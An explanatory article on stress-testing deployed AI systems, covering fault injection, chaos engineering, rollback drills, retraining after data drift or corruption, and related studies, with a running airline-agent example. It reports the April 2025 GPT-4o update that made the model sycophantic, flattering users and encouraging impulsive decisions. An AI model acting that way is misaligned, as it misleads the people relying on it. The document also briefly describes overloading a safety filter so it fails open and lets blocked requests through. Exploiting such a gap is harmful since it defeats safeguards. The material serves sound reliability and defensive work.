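# Stress-testing AI systems: rollback, retraining, bad data, heavy load and component failures

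## What these tests are and how one is run

Stress-testing an AI system means deliberately disturbing it under controlled conditions to find weaknesses that stay hidden while everything works. The tester may restore an earlier version, retrain the model, feed the system noisy or incomplete data, send it more requests than it can handle, or break one of its parts. The practice comes from hardware and software engineering, where *fault injection* means deliberately introducing a chosen fault, and *chaos engineering* means running experiments that inject faults into a running system, often one in real use. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a manifesto last revised in 2019, describes the aim as building confidence that a system can withstand "turbulent conditions in production", meaning in live service.

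### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI system in use has many parts besides the model. For example, an airline might run a customer-service *agent*, a language model that works in steps and acts through tools. A customer writes that the airline has cancelled her flight and asks for a refund. Software on the airline's servers combines her message with a *prompt*, the standing instructions about tone, limits and procedure. A document search finds the relevant passages of the refund policy and adds them. The model, a very large set of learned numbers, processes this text and produces the next step. This is often a *tool call*, a structured request to outside software, in this case the booking database. The database's reply goes back to the model, which may then call the payment tool before writing an answer. A safety filter, often a smaller model, checks the answer before the customer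 sees it.

Each test disturbs a different place in this chain.

| Part | What a tester does to it |
|---|---|
| Model | Return it to an earlier version, retrain it on newer or damaged data, or corrupt a number during its computation |
| Prompt | Restore an older wording while the rest of the system stays new |
| Messages and documents | Add typing errors and garbled text, or remove passages and fields |
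| Document search | Slow it down, stop it, or make it return nothing |
| Tools | Delay their replies, return errors, or cut a reply short |
| Safety filter | Make it unavailable and see whether unchecked answers go out (*fail-open*) or the service stops (*fail-closed*) |
| Servers | Send more requests than they can complete in time, or switch some of them off |

Some weaknesses involve more than one part of the system. For example, an older prompt may refer to a payment tool by a name that has since changed. Refunds then fail, even though the prompt and the tool each work on their own.

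### Faults, failures and silent failures

These tests take their vocabulary from dependability research. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) explains how a fault leads to a failure. A *fault* is the underlying cause of trouble, such as a broken server or a bad setting. It can produce a wrong internal state, and if that state reaches the user, the result is a *failure*, a departure from the service the user should get. Many wrong states never reach the user, because a spare part takes over or because nothing needs the wrong value. A fault can also lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

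Suppose that a machine behind the airline's document search runs out of memory. The search returns an empty list, and the model composes its answer without the policy text. If the answer misstates the refund rule, the service has failed, whether or not anyone notices. This is a *silent failure*: the output is plausible and no error message appears. The customer sees a polite paragraph, and the airline's dashboard shows a request completed in two seconds. (Readers who go to the older literature should know that Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. Their "unsignaled failure" comes closer to the sense here.)

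An ordinary accuracy test gives little warning of such problems. The tester gives the system a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers. The questions are cleanly typed, the servers are lightly loaded, and all the components work. The airline's agent might answer 95% of the questions correctly, but the airline would still not know how well the agent answers when the search is down.

Programmers call the undisturbed route through a program the happy path. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), an article from a team at the streaming company Netflix, describes how strongly engineers are tempted to test only that path. It cites a study in which mishandled non-fatal errors accounted for 92% of catastrophic system failures. That figure is for conventional software and can't be used as an estimate for AI, but mishandled errors can cause failures in AI systems in the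 same way. In one of the Netflix team's own cases, a service returned a temporary error to a cache, which stores recent replies to avoid computing them again. The cache saved the error and returned it to other callers who made the same request. Testing the service or the cache alone would not have exposed this. A cache in front of the airline's agent could likewise store a wrong answer and keep returning it, with nothing to distinguish it from a right one.

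### Where the method comes from

Hardware engineers began injecting faults in the 1970s, at first by shorting connections on circuit boards to see what happened, and later by bombarding chips with radiation. Software versions followed, including the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) describes how Ballista was used to test ten operating systems. It called each function with combinations of ordinary and exceptional values, such as zero, minus one, the largest number the machine can hold, or a file that no longer exists. For the function that reads a file, combining 13 file values, 15 memory areas and 16 lengths gave 3,120 tests. Depending on the operating system, 42% to 63% of the functions tested crashed or hung at least once, and on three systems a single function could crash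 the whole machine.

Ballista checked only whether a function crashed or hung, so it needed no description of what each function should do. This made it easy to apply to 233 functions, but it also meant that Ballista could not detect silent failures, in which a function returns normally when it should report an error. Some of the functions that passed may therefore have been faulty too.

In the early 2000s Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, extended the idea at Amazon from components to whole organisations, including their people and procedures. In his GameDay exercises, his team warned staff months ahead that a data centre would go down, without saying which one or at what hour, and then cut the power. Google ran similar exercises. During one, it discovered that the system for alerting its engineers was in a building it had just taken out of service. According to USENIX's *GameDay*,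 a summary of a talk by Robbins, he advised beginners to start with small failures, announced in advance, and work up to the component everybody is afraid to switch off.

Netflix automated the disturbance with Chaos Monkey, a tool that shuts down randomly chosen servers while they are handling customers' requests. The tool is usually dated to 2011, but *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly*, a blog post from December 2010, already quotes Netflix's John Ciancutti on it. Netflix had moved to rented cloud servers, any of which could become unavailable at any moment because of a power cut, a bad disk or a network fault. Netflix (2011) compared the tool to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon, so that you know the spare has air in it before you need it on a motorway at night. Chaos Monkey therefore ran in the middle of the business day, with engineers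 standing by. Because the shutdowns were random and kept happening, no team could treat the loss of a machine as rare or as someone else's problem. Basiri and colleagues reported that by 2017 all Netflix engineers routinely designed for such losses.

Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey* observed that an Amazon outage of several days took down a number of large websites in 2011, but not Netflix. That is encouraging, though one outage cannot separate the effect of Chaos Monkey from that of the spare capacity it was exercising. *The Antifragile Organization*, an article on Netflix's practice, points out that the system can replace a dead server with a healthy one, but a server that still answers, slowly or only some of the time, is harder to detect and survive. Netflix therefore built a separate tool that delays messages between services.

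### One experiment, step by step

Besides the random shutdowns, Netflix began running experiments that compare users whose service is disturbed with users whose service is not. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform Netflix used for them. The paper's worked example is the bookmarks service, which stores where a viewer stopped watching a film. The airline could run a very similar experiment on its document search.

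The tester first measures the system's normal behaviour, called the *steady state*, to compare with its behaviour when disturbed. Netflix counts how many video streams start successfully each second. This number rises and falls predictably over a day and drops when people cannot watch. Processor load would be a poor main measure because it can rise without making anything worse for viewers. The airline would record response times and failed requests, but it would also need a measure of quality, such as the share of refund answers that match the written policy.

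The testers then predict what will happen. Netflix's engineers expect that if the bookmarks service fails, viewers will still be able to start videos but will lose their place. The airline might predict that, with the search down, its agent will tell customers that it cannot look up the rules and will transfer them to a member of staff. These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, and the testers run the experiment to try to disprove them.

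The tester now injects one fault. In the worked example, the platform randomly assigns 1% of active users to the experimental group and another 1% to the control group. The service that calls bookmarks runs on 180 servers, so the platform starts a two-server copy of it for each group. Requests from the experimental group carry a label that makes every call to bookmarks return an error. The control group also runs on new servers but gets no fault, so neither the new servers nor the time of day can explain a difference between the groups.

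The share of users, requests or machines that a test can affect is its *blast radius*. Netflix set several limits on it:

- all experiments running at once may touch at most 5% of the traffic in any one region
- experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five
- no experiment runs while engineers are moving traffic away from a region in trouble

A test can exceed its planned limits. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter from a book by Netflix engineers, reports that some experiments set off cascading failures and reached more users than planned, and that the team had to halt them. The chapter also notes that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of backup power for the coolant pumps.

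The tester therefore sets a stop condition beforehand. Netflix's main monitoring data was typically five minutes old, too old for this purpose, so the platform set up a separate count of successful and failed video starts that arrived every second. It ended the experiment automatically if the harm to customers looked excessive. A single malfunctioning television that repeated the same error could make a healthy group appear to be failing, so the engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially. The airline has the opposite problem, because a stop condition that counts error messages will never detect silent failures. It would do better to watch for something like refunds larger than the policy allows.

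When the run ends, the tester compares the groups, each of which needs enough users that chance alone would rarely produce the difference between them. In one experiment that Basiri and colleagues report, Netflix added about 900 milliseconds of delay to a call. Every worker thread in the pool reserved for that call was soon waiting, so none was free for new requests, and for a time the software served its default response to everyone. The time limit on the call was far longer than the call normally needed, and the fix was to shorten it.

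After the repair, the tester runs the experiment again and keeps rerunning it, because each later change to the system makes the old result less reliable. Netflix's engineers changed code and settings hundreds of times a day. For the airline, such changes would include a new model version, a reworded prompt or a new batch of policy documents.

Passing a test shows only that the system can handle the fault that was injected. Netflix once made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. Later, in a real incident, none of that service's machines appeared in the directory that other services use to find them, and the testing tool could not simulate that failure. Overall figures also hide failures that affect few users. If one rare brand of television stops working altogether, the total number of video starts barely changes. Similarly, the airline could miss a breakdown that affects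 only customers who write in Estonian.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly favors experimenting on live customer traffic, arguing that no copy reproduces it, but the question is less settled than this suggests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a literature review, found surprisingly few sources that dealt with experiments in production. Netflix tried each new tool in a test environment until it had no effect users would notice, then on services that volunteered, and only after some months on all services except those that opted out. The airline has good reason to follow the same order, because its agent can pay out money. With a dummy payment tool, the airline can watch the agent grant a wrong refund without paying it.

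### What differs for AI

Netflix counts its service as available when people can watch videos. By a similar measure, an airline's agent that replies to every message in two seconds is fully available, even if it quotes a refund rule that the airline dropped last year. The agent would also pass Ballista's test, which checks for crashes and hangs.

Fallbacks, the defaults that a service uses when one of its parts is down, also behave differently in a system built on a language model. If Netflix's recommendations fail, customers see a list of popular titles, which is less useful than personal picks but still accurate. The company's rule, as Coding Horror quotes it, was to lower the quality of the response "but we still respond". A language model without the policy text can still produce a fluent answer from patterns in its training data, and this fallback, which nobody designed, may be false.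 For the airline, it may well be better if the agent refuses to answer or transfers the customer to staff, and an experiment can show what the agent does.

Language models commonly choose each next word partly at random, so a healthy system can give two different answers to the same question. One wrong answer after a fault is therefore weak evidence that the fault caused it. The tester has to repeat the questions with and without the fault and compare the rates of wrong answers, which makes the control group more important than it was for video.

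Correctness is also hard to define. Several quite different replies to an upset customer may all be good, and two human graders may disagree about whether another is. A program can easily check some outcomes, such as the sum paid, the booking changed or the clause cited. The rest must be graded by a human or a second model, whose mistakes then affect the measurement. It seems sensible to define the steady state as much as possible by what the agent did, which the databases record, and less by how its replies read.

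In 2018, Lanigan, Guttendorf and colleagues, including Koopman of the Ballista project, still described robustness testing for autonomous systems as "relatively uncharted territory". Researchers have since built benchmarks that deliberately break an agent's tools.

### Accidents and opponents

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, resembles stress-testing but is used to answer a different question, because a real or simulated opponent chooses the disturbance in order to do harm. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault and place it on the same causal chain as any other fault. Practical guides sometimes group the two kinds of testing. For example, RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* lists server crashes and hostile prompts under one heading, along with canary releases, in which a new version gets a small share of real traffic before the rest.

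Tests for accidents and tests for attacks are worth keeping separate because an attacker can trigger a rare fault repeatedly. An engineer who tests for accidents picks faults by how likely they are and how much damage they would do, often using records of past outages. If a certain garbled message makes the airline's agent grant an undeserved refund, and the message arrives by chance once in a million conversations, the airline can tolerate it. But an attacker who discovers the message will send it every day. A low failure rate on randomly garbled text therefore does not show that the agent can withstand attacks, and an agent that withstands every hostile prompt may still fail when a server goes down.

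Stress tests can also expose ordinary weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. If the airline's safety filter fails open under heavy load, an attacker could create that load deliberately and then send a request the filter would normally block. An engineer who overloads the filter in a routine test finds the same gap without having to imagine who might use it.

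## Rolling back to an earlier version

A *rollback* returns a deployed system to an earlier version known to work. It is often the fastest way to fix a bad update, since engineers can do it before they understand what went wrong. But a team that has never tried it doesn't know whether the old version still starts, how long the switch takes, or whether the old model still works with the rest of the system. The team can find out by rolling back deliberately on a quiet day and measuring what happens.

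### What has to go back together

In ordinary software, restoring the previous code brings back the previous behaviour. This is not enough for an AI system, as Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, explains (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle). Alenezi describes a release as a configuration of six items:

c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e)

Here k is the code, d a snapshot of the data, f the feature definitions (the rules for computing a model's inputs from raw records), θ the model's weights, p the prompt, and e the environment in which the software runs. The system's behaviour is a function of all six, so a rollback has to restore all of c, not just the model. Engineers therefore need a record, for each release, of everything the model depended on, including any search index.

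Suppose that the airline restores its previous models and leaves one other part at the newer version.

| Part left at the newer version | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The newer prompt no longer spells out when to transfer a customer to staff, because the newer model did this unprompted. The older model never transfers anyone. |
| Feature definitions | A fraud model used to receive the age of a booking in days and now receives it in hours. It treats a two-day-old booking as 48 days old. |
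| Search index | The search returns unrelated passages, because the newer embedding model produced the stored data. |
| Tool formats | The payment tool now expects cents. The older model sends "120" for a refund of 120 euros, and the customer gets 1.20. |
| Code | The newer code looks for a field that the older model never writes, and stops with an error. |

Only the code example produces an error message. The others fail silently, which would confuse the engineers because they have just restored a model that worked well for months.

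An *embedding model* turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The airline runs every passage of its policy documents through this model once and stores the results in the search index. When a customer asks a question, the same model converts it into an embedding, and the database returns the passages with the closest embeddings.

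Now suppose the airline upgraded its embedding model last month and rebuilt the index. Refund answers then got worse, so the engineers restored the older models, including the embedding model, but left the index alone. The older embedding model converts the customer's question into a list of numbers, and the database compares them with the numbers in the index, which came from the newer model. Nothing makes two separately trained models use the same position in the list for the same aspect of meaning, so the closest match to a refund question may be a passage about travelling with pets. If the two models produce lists of different lengths, the database will normally reject the query and somebody will notice at once. If the lengths match, the database returns the usual number of passages and the agent writes an answer from them.

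*Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) measured this mismatch in the opposite direction, with questions embedded by a newer model and an index built by an older one. Each index held a million items, and a perfect score meant returning the passages the newer model would have found in its own index. The mismatched search scored between 59% and 72% on three text collections, and 21% when the stored embeddings came from a much simpler model. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on images. Without special measures, a newer encoder searching an older encoder's index never beat the older encoder searching its own, even across a series of 50 versions.

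Vejendla's remedy was an adapter, a small model that translates one set of numbers into the other. In the three main text comparisons it raised the score to between 95% and 99%, but when the stored embeddings came from the much simpler kind of model, the best adapter reached only about 72%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, got far worse results with a stricter test, which measured whether the search found the passages that people had judged relevant. On one typical upgrade, a simple adapter of the kind Vejendla used reached 47% of the newer model's score, and the best of five kinds reached 64%. On all but one of the pairs tested, every adapter did worse than keeping the old model and its old index. An adapter is therefore a poor substitute for restoring the matching index in a rollback. Using the older model with its matching index loses little accuracy by comparison,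 since in the same upgrade the older model found 83% of the relevant passages and the newer one found 88%.

The old index has to exist, though. Zhao and colleagues describe the usual upgrade, in which engineers build a second index, switch traffic to it and later delete the first. Until the deletion, the company pays for twice the storage and has to add every new document to both indexes. After it, going back means converting every document again, which takes days of computing for hundreds of millions of documents. An airline with a few thousand pages of policy could do it in about an hour. It might still have a problem if the old index stopped receiving documents on the day of the upgrade, because the restored search would miss any refund rule published since then.

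### A rollback drill

Suppose the airline runs release 42 and has kept release 41. For the drill, an engineer prepares release 43 with a deliberate defect. Its prompt gives customers 14 days to claim a refund, but the policy allows 30. The engineer installs it in a test copy of the system with a dummy payment tool and sends it a stream of recorded customer questions. The staff on duty know that a drill will happen that day but not what the defect is.

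The drill first tests whether any check detects the problem. Response times and error counts will look normal. A check that compares refund answers with the written policy should detect it, and a rise in the number of customers who ask for a human might also reveal it. A single measure is more likely to miss a problem than several used together. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for simulated robots that tracks several signals after each upgrade, including the task success rate, the number of warnings about broken rules, and how often someone has to intervene.

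Someone then has to decide whether to roll back. It helps to write down beforehand who may order a rollback and at what metric reading, because an engineer at three in the morning will be tempted to look for a small fix first. During the drill, testers record how long the decision took and whether the person making it had the information they needed.

The switch itself should be a change of one setting that sends new conversations to release 42, with its own prompt, index and tool formats. Conversations already under way are harder, since they contain tool calls in release 43's format. The airline can let them finish, which prolongs the harm, or pass them to staff. (If the agent has halfway changed a booking, undoing that is a separate problem.)

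Next, the engineers confirm that the whole configuration was rolled back. Each server reports the version of every part it is running. The engineers run a few fixed questions through the document search and compare the passages with those that release 42 returned before the drill. They also make a dummy refund and check the amount. They empty the cache because it may otherwise keep serving release 43's answers.

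The most useful single measure of a rollback is the time from the first wrong answer to the last. A team that measures only from the start of the rollback may report a four-minute recovery when customers had been getting wrong answers for two days. Dividing the total into the time taken to detect the problem, decide to roll back, switch versions and check the result shows which stage to shorten.

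Some effects remain after even a perfect rollback:

- Customers have read the messages. Some have missed the real deadline because they believed a false one.
- Refunds have gone out and bookings have changed.
- Release 43 may have saved records in a new format that the older code can't read.
- Its conversations are in the logs, from which the airline may later train another model.

For the first two, recovery means finding the affected customers and writing to them, so the drill should include making a list of those customers. The airline can do this only if it stored the release number with every answer. Alenezi asks for such records, which let engineers trace any output to the exact code, data and model behind it.

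A developer that has published a model's weights cannot fully roll the model back. It can release a corrected version and ask people to use it, but it cannot remove copies of the old version that others have already downloaded.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

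Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, including those on behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model said that it felt slightly off, though they were mostly thinking of its tone. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the expert testers' impressions, and it released the update.

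OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, then gave a more specific explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and one of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that flatters people will do well on a measure of whether people like it, which also helps explain why the A/B test missed the problem. An automatic rollback trigger based on that measure would have missed it too.

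The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the model's prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

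The episode lasted about five days, and noticing the problem took about three of them. A faster switch would have saved a day at most. The emergency prompt was a sensible first step, since a company can change a prompt much more quickly than it can replace a model on thousands of machines. But the prompt is also one more thing to keep track of, because an instruction written to restrain the new model may not suit the old one.

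OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and to announce even small updates, since it had not announced this one in advance. Most of these changes make a bad release less likely, but none of them helps people who had already acted on the bad version's advice.

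### Two experiments with robots

The GPT-4o case is a single successful rollback. In two studies of simulated robots, overlapping teams performed enough rollbacks to count failures.

Qin and colleagues simulated a robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. After upgrading its skills, they added noise to the sensors, delayed the motors, shifted the objects' positions, or did all three at once. When the monitor detected trouble, the system tried to return to the earlier version of the skill. It got back to a safe working state in 79.6% of attempts, with 48 attempts in each of five runs. The rates for the different disturbances ranged from 78% to 82%, too close to rank given the variation between runs.

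Even after a successful rollback, the robot completed only some of the tasks it had managed before, as expected, because the noise and delays also affect the old version. Rollback can undo a bad update but not *drift*, a change in the incoming data or in the relation the model has learned. If an airline's agent starts failing because customers are asking about a new kind of ticket, the airline will gain little from restoring an older agent that has no information about it either, and may need to retrain.

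An upgrade can also prevent a later rollback. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new grasping skill that succeeds more often but skips a gripper alignment check that is optional for grasping but required for rollback. Their system therefore tests whether rollback would still be possible before it accepts an upgrade. They estimate that the success rate would drop from 79.6% to 58.3% without this test, but they did not rerun the experiment to confirm this and calculated most such estimates from recorded runs.

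The second study, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether an automatic trigger detects bad updates. A simulated two-armed robot learned to put a peg into a hole over 13 rounds of training, each of which produced a new version of its skills. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers secretly replaced the new version with one damaged by adding random noise to its weights. The system restored the previous version whenever performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

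In three of the four runs, the trigger caught all three damaged versions, but in the fourth it caught none. The drops in that run were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all under the limit, so the trigger worked as designed and the robot kept the damaged skills.

This was partly bad luck, because the fault was of borderline size. When the researchers later added the same amount of noise to the final version from the fourth run, performance fell by about 18% on average, but by less than 15% in one of three trials. Noise at two-fifths of that amount or less did not set off the trigger in any run. The choice of baseline also mattered, since the 13.4% drop becomes 19.2% when measured against the mean of the preceding three rounds instead of the median that the trigger used. A catch rate of nine out of twelve is therefore not very informative. Engineers would learn more by injecting faults of several sizes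 and finding the size at which the trigger starts to respond.

The same rule would be very lax for the airline. If its agent normally answers 95% of refund questions correctly, a fall of 15% brings that to just under 81%. The share of wrong answers could therefore nearly quadruple, from 5% to 19%, before the rule triggered a rollback. A stricter limit would catch smaller declines, but it would also trigger more rollbacks because of chance variation.

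The researchers also tried checking each version before release. The robot performed 30 practice attempts with the old and new versions, and the system rejected the new one if it scored more than 10% worse. This stopped all twelve damaged versions, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen damage well above that limit. It also rejected 22.5% of the versions they had not damaged, though some of those may have been worse, since training can go wrong by itself. Unlike a trigger, this check can catch a bad version before anyone uses it.

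### Regressions behind a better average

Both robot systems used mainly overall scores to evaluate a version. A new version can score better overall and still fail at things the old one did well, and a trigger based on the average won't fire in that case.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built a tool that looks for such cases in programs that classify text. It takes an example that both versions classify correctly, changes it in a way that should have a predictable effect, and compares the results. For instance, adding stray spaces to a sentence should not change the answer. The authors compared four successive versions of a language classifier. They retrained the first to get the second, trained a smaller model to imitate the second (*distillation*) to get the third, and stored the third's numbers less precisely to save memory (*quantisation*) to get the fourth.

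In 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In the clearest case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share that stayed correct when stray spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed this regression. Distillation caused the most regressions and quantisation only one. These were small classifiers of an older type, so the counts are weak evidence about a modern agent, but the method of comparing two versions on the same altered inputs is easy to apply to one. The airline could test each release with the typing errors its customers make.

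Rolling back may not be the right response to a regression like this, because the old version was much worse on clean text. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examine a compromise in which the new model answers most requests and the old one answers those the new one is likely to get wrong. They study *negative flips*, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one version of the Qwen model said the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and its successor said the howler monkey.

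Such flips are fairly common. In five model updates tested on 164 programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each new model failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. To send these problems back to the old model, a system has to recognise them without knowing the right answer. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how far the two models disagreed about the likelihood of a given answer. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of disagreement helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. Combining several signs rarely beat using the best one alone.

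They did show, as a proof of concept, that some of the disagreement measures can support this partial rollback. But the company must keep two complete configurations running, and both models have to process the same request to produce a disagreement measure. The measures also require access to the models' internal numbers, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't get.

Another way to find regressions, which takes fewer resources, is to run the new version alongside the old one on real requests, act only on the old version's outputs, and compare the two. In the robot-arm study, Qin and colleagues found 40% of the regressions only this way, after tests in isolation had missed them.

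### When the provider withdraws the model

Rolling back requires the old version to still be available. An airline that rents its model from a provider does not hold the weights, and the provider can change or withdraw the model at any time. A government can also force the provider to do so.

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of its users on that scale, so the order shut the models down for everyone, including Americans, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). They came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About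 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A business that had built its service on either model and had no substitute lost access to that model for nearly three weeks.

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of export control law as unprecedented and reported concern among developers and their customers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that customers might conclude they should not build on American AI. However, customers who switched to a provider in another country would then depend on that country's government. A tested substitute protects against more ways of losing access to a model, including a provider's bankruptcy or the ordinary retirement of an old model.

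People working on AI governance had already considered such withdrawals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats a 2023 list of five things a developer can do about a dangerous model after release: restrict certain users, limit how often people can use it, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. It describes a shutdown as a relatively extreme step that could badly disrupt services built on the model, and calls for methods to reduce the disruption. Advice at the time was for developers to agree with customers in advance that such steps might be taken. The June order began as the mildest of the five, a restriction on certain users, and became a shutdown only because the provider couldn't apply it selectively, so customers can't assume that a mild measure will stay mild.

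The airline can rehearse this loss too. In the test copy, engineers block every call to the main model and watch what the agent does. The simplest fallback is a menu, with no language model, that shows the refund rules and connects the customer to staff. A better one is a second model that the airline has already tested with a prompt and tool formats written for it, since a prompt tuned for one company's model may work badly with another's. The June order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so a customer with a working configuration for an older Claude model could presumably have gone back to that. A model from another provider, or one whose weights the airline has downloaded, would still be available even if an order covered everything a single company sells.

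If the airline also rents its embedding model, it should rehearse losing that model separately. Without it, the airline can't convert new questions into numbers comparable to those in the stored index, so the index becomes useless even though it still contains every document. The airline would have to choose another embedding model and convert its documents again before the search could return any passages.

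## Retraining after drift or bad data

Restoring an older model does little good if the world has changed since it was trained. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on more recent data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which follows a schedule, from informed retraining, which starts when a drift detector finds that the incoming data have changed. With either method, if the recent data come from a broken feed, the pipeline will train the model on them as if they were good, and every step will finish without an error message. A test of retraining must therefore check whether anything stops the pipeline when the data are bad.

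### Drift and corruption

Suppose the airline has a model that scores refund claims for fraud. One of its inputs is the age of the booking in days, and claims on same-day bookings have often been fraudulent. One week, the share of claims with a booking age of zero triples. The increase has at least three possible explanations.

| What happened | What changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A last-minute sale brings more same-day bookings, which are as risky as before | The inputs alone | Often none |
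| A new free-cancellation offer leads honest customers to book and cancel on the same day | The relation between the inputs and the right answer (*real drift*) | Retrain |
| The software can no longer match claims to bookings and enters zero for the age | The record of the inputs (*corruption*) | Repair the feed |

Let X be the inputs and Y the right answer. The sale changes P(X), how often each input occurs, but not P(Y | X), the chance of fraud given the inputs. Real drift changes P(Y | X). Corruption changes neither, since the claims are the same. But it looks like real drift in the recorded data, because many of the claims with a recorded booking age of zero are now honest ones on older bookings. If the airline retrains on these records, the model learns that a booking age of zero doesn't suggest fraud. Once somebody repairs the feed, the model will let real same-day fraud through.

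Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much it matters to identify the cause of a data shift correctly. Their model predicted which customers of a music streaming service would cancel. They lowered the recorded listening activity in two ways, by including more customers who listened less and by setting activity to zero in a random half of the records, as a failed database join would. They then estimated the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) without using the new labels, because in practice it takes weeks to learn who has cancelled. A standard method that assumes the customers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes the recording has changed was off by 0.05 for the failed join and 0.41 for the real change. Assuming the score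 had not changed gave errors of 0.12 for the real change and 0.09 for the failed join, so in both cases assuming the wrong cause gave a larger error than assuming the score was the same.

Engineers can't identify the cause of a shift from the incoming numbers alone. They have to look at the pipeline, for instance by recording how many claims were matched to a booking and how old each source table is. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to the harm. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join that empties a whole group of columns might have little effect, while a short delay in one other column could reduce accuracy a lot.

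### Rehearsing a retraining

The airline can rehearse retraining in a test copy of its system, where the resulting models never score a real claim. The simplest exercise is to rebuild the current model from stored data and code. This often fails for ordinary reasons, such as someone having overwritten a data table. A team that can't rebuild the model also can't retrain it with bad data removed, so finding this out early is useful.

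The rebuilt model won't be identical to the original. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the *random seed* determines them. The engineers should train perhaps five models with different seeds and see how much they differ. If their accuracies differ by up to two percentage points, a new model's one-point lead over the old one may be due only to its seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) showed by simulation that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to conclude that one model is better than another. Comparing the models also gives a baseline for the negative flips that Sheng and Lu studied, since two models that differ only in their seed will each get some questions right that the other gets wrong.

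Each of the five models should also go through the airline's stress tests, because accuracy on ordinary data is not enough to compare them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that image classifiers differing only in their random seed could score nearly the same on ordinary tests but substantially differently on stress tests.

Next, the engineers remove a known bad batch. Suppose the feed entered false zeros for one week in March. They have to find every claim from that week, delete or correct it, retrain, and list every other model that learned from the same records. The urgency depends on how much history the model trains on. If it trains on a *sliding window*, which keeps only the newest data, the bad week makes up a large share of the training set but eventually drops out by itself. If it trains on the full history, the bad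 week makes up a smaller share but stays until someone removes it.

Finally, they deliberately corrupt some data and see whether any check stops it. They might set the booking age to zero in a fifth of last month's claims, start the normal retraining process, and record how far the bad data get. If the final accuracy test takes its examples from the same feed, the new model will do well because the test contains the same false zeros. The airline therefore needs a set of clean, checked examples that doesn't come through the pipeline.

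Catching one planted corruption is weak evidence that a check works. Alenezi calls a check statistically sound at level δ if its probability of accepting an unacceptable system is at most δ. If the airline plants 20 different corruptions and catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence).

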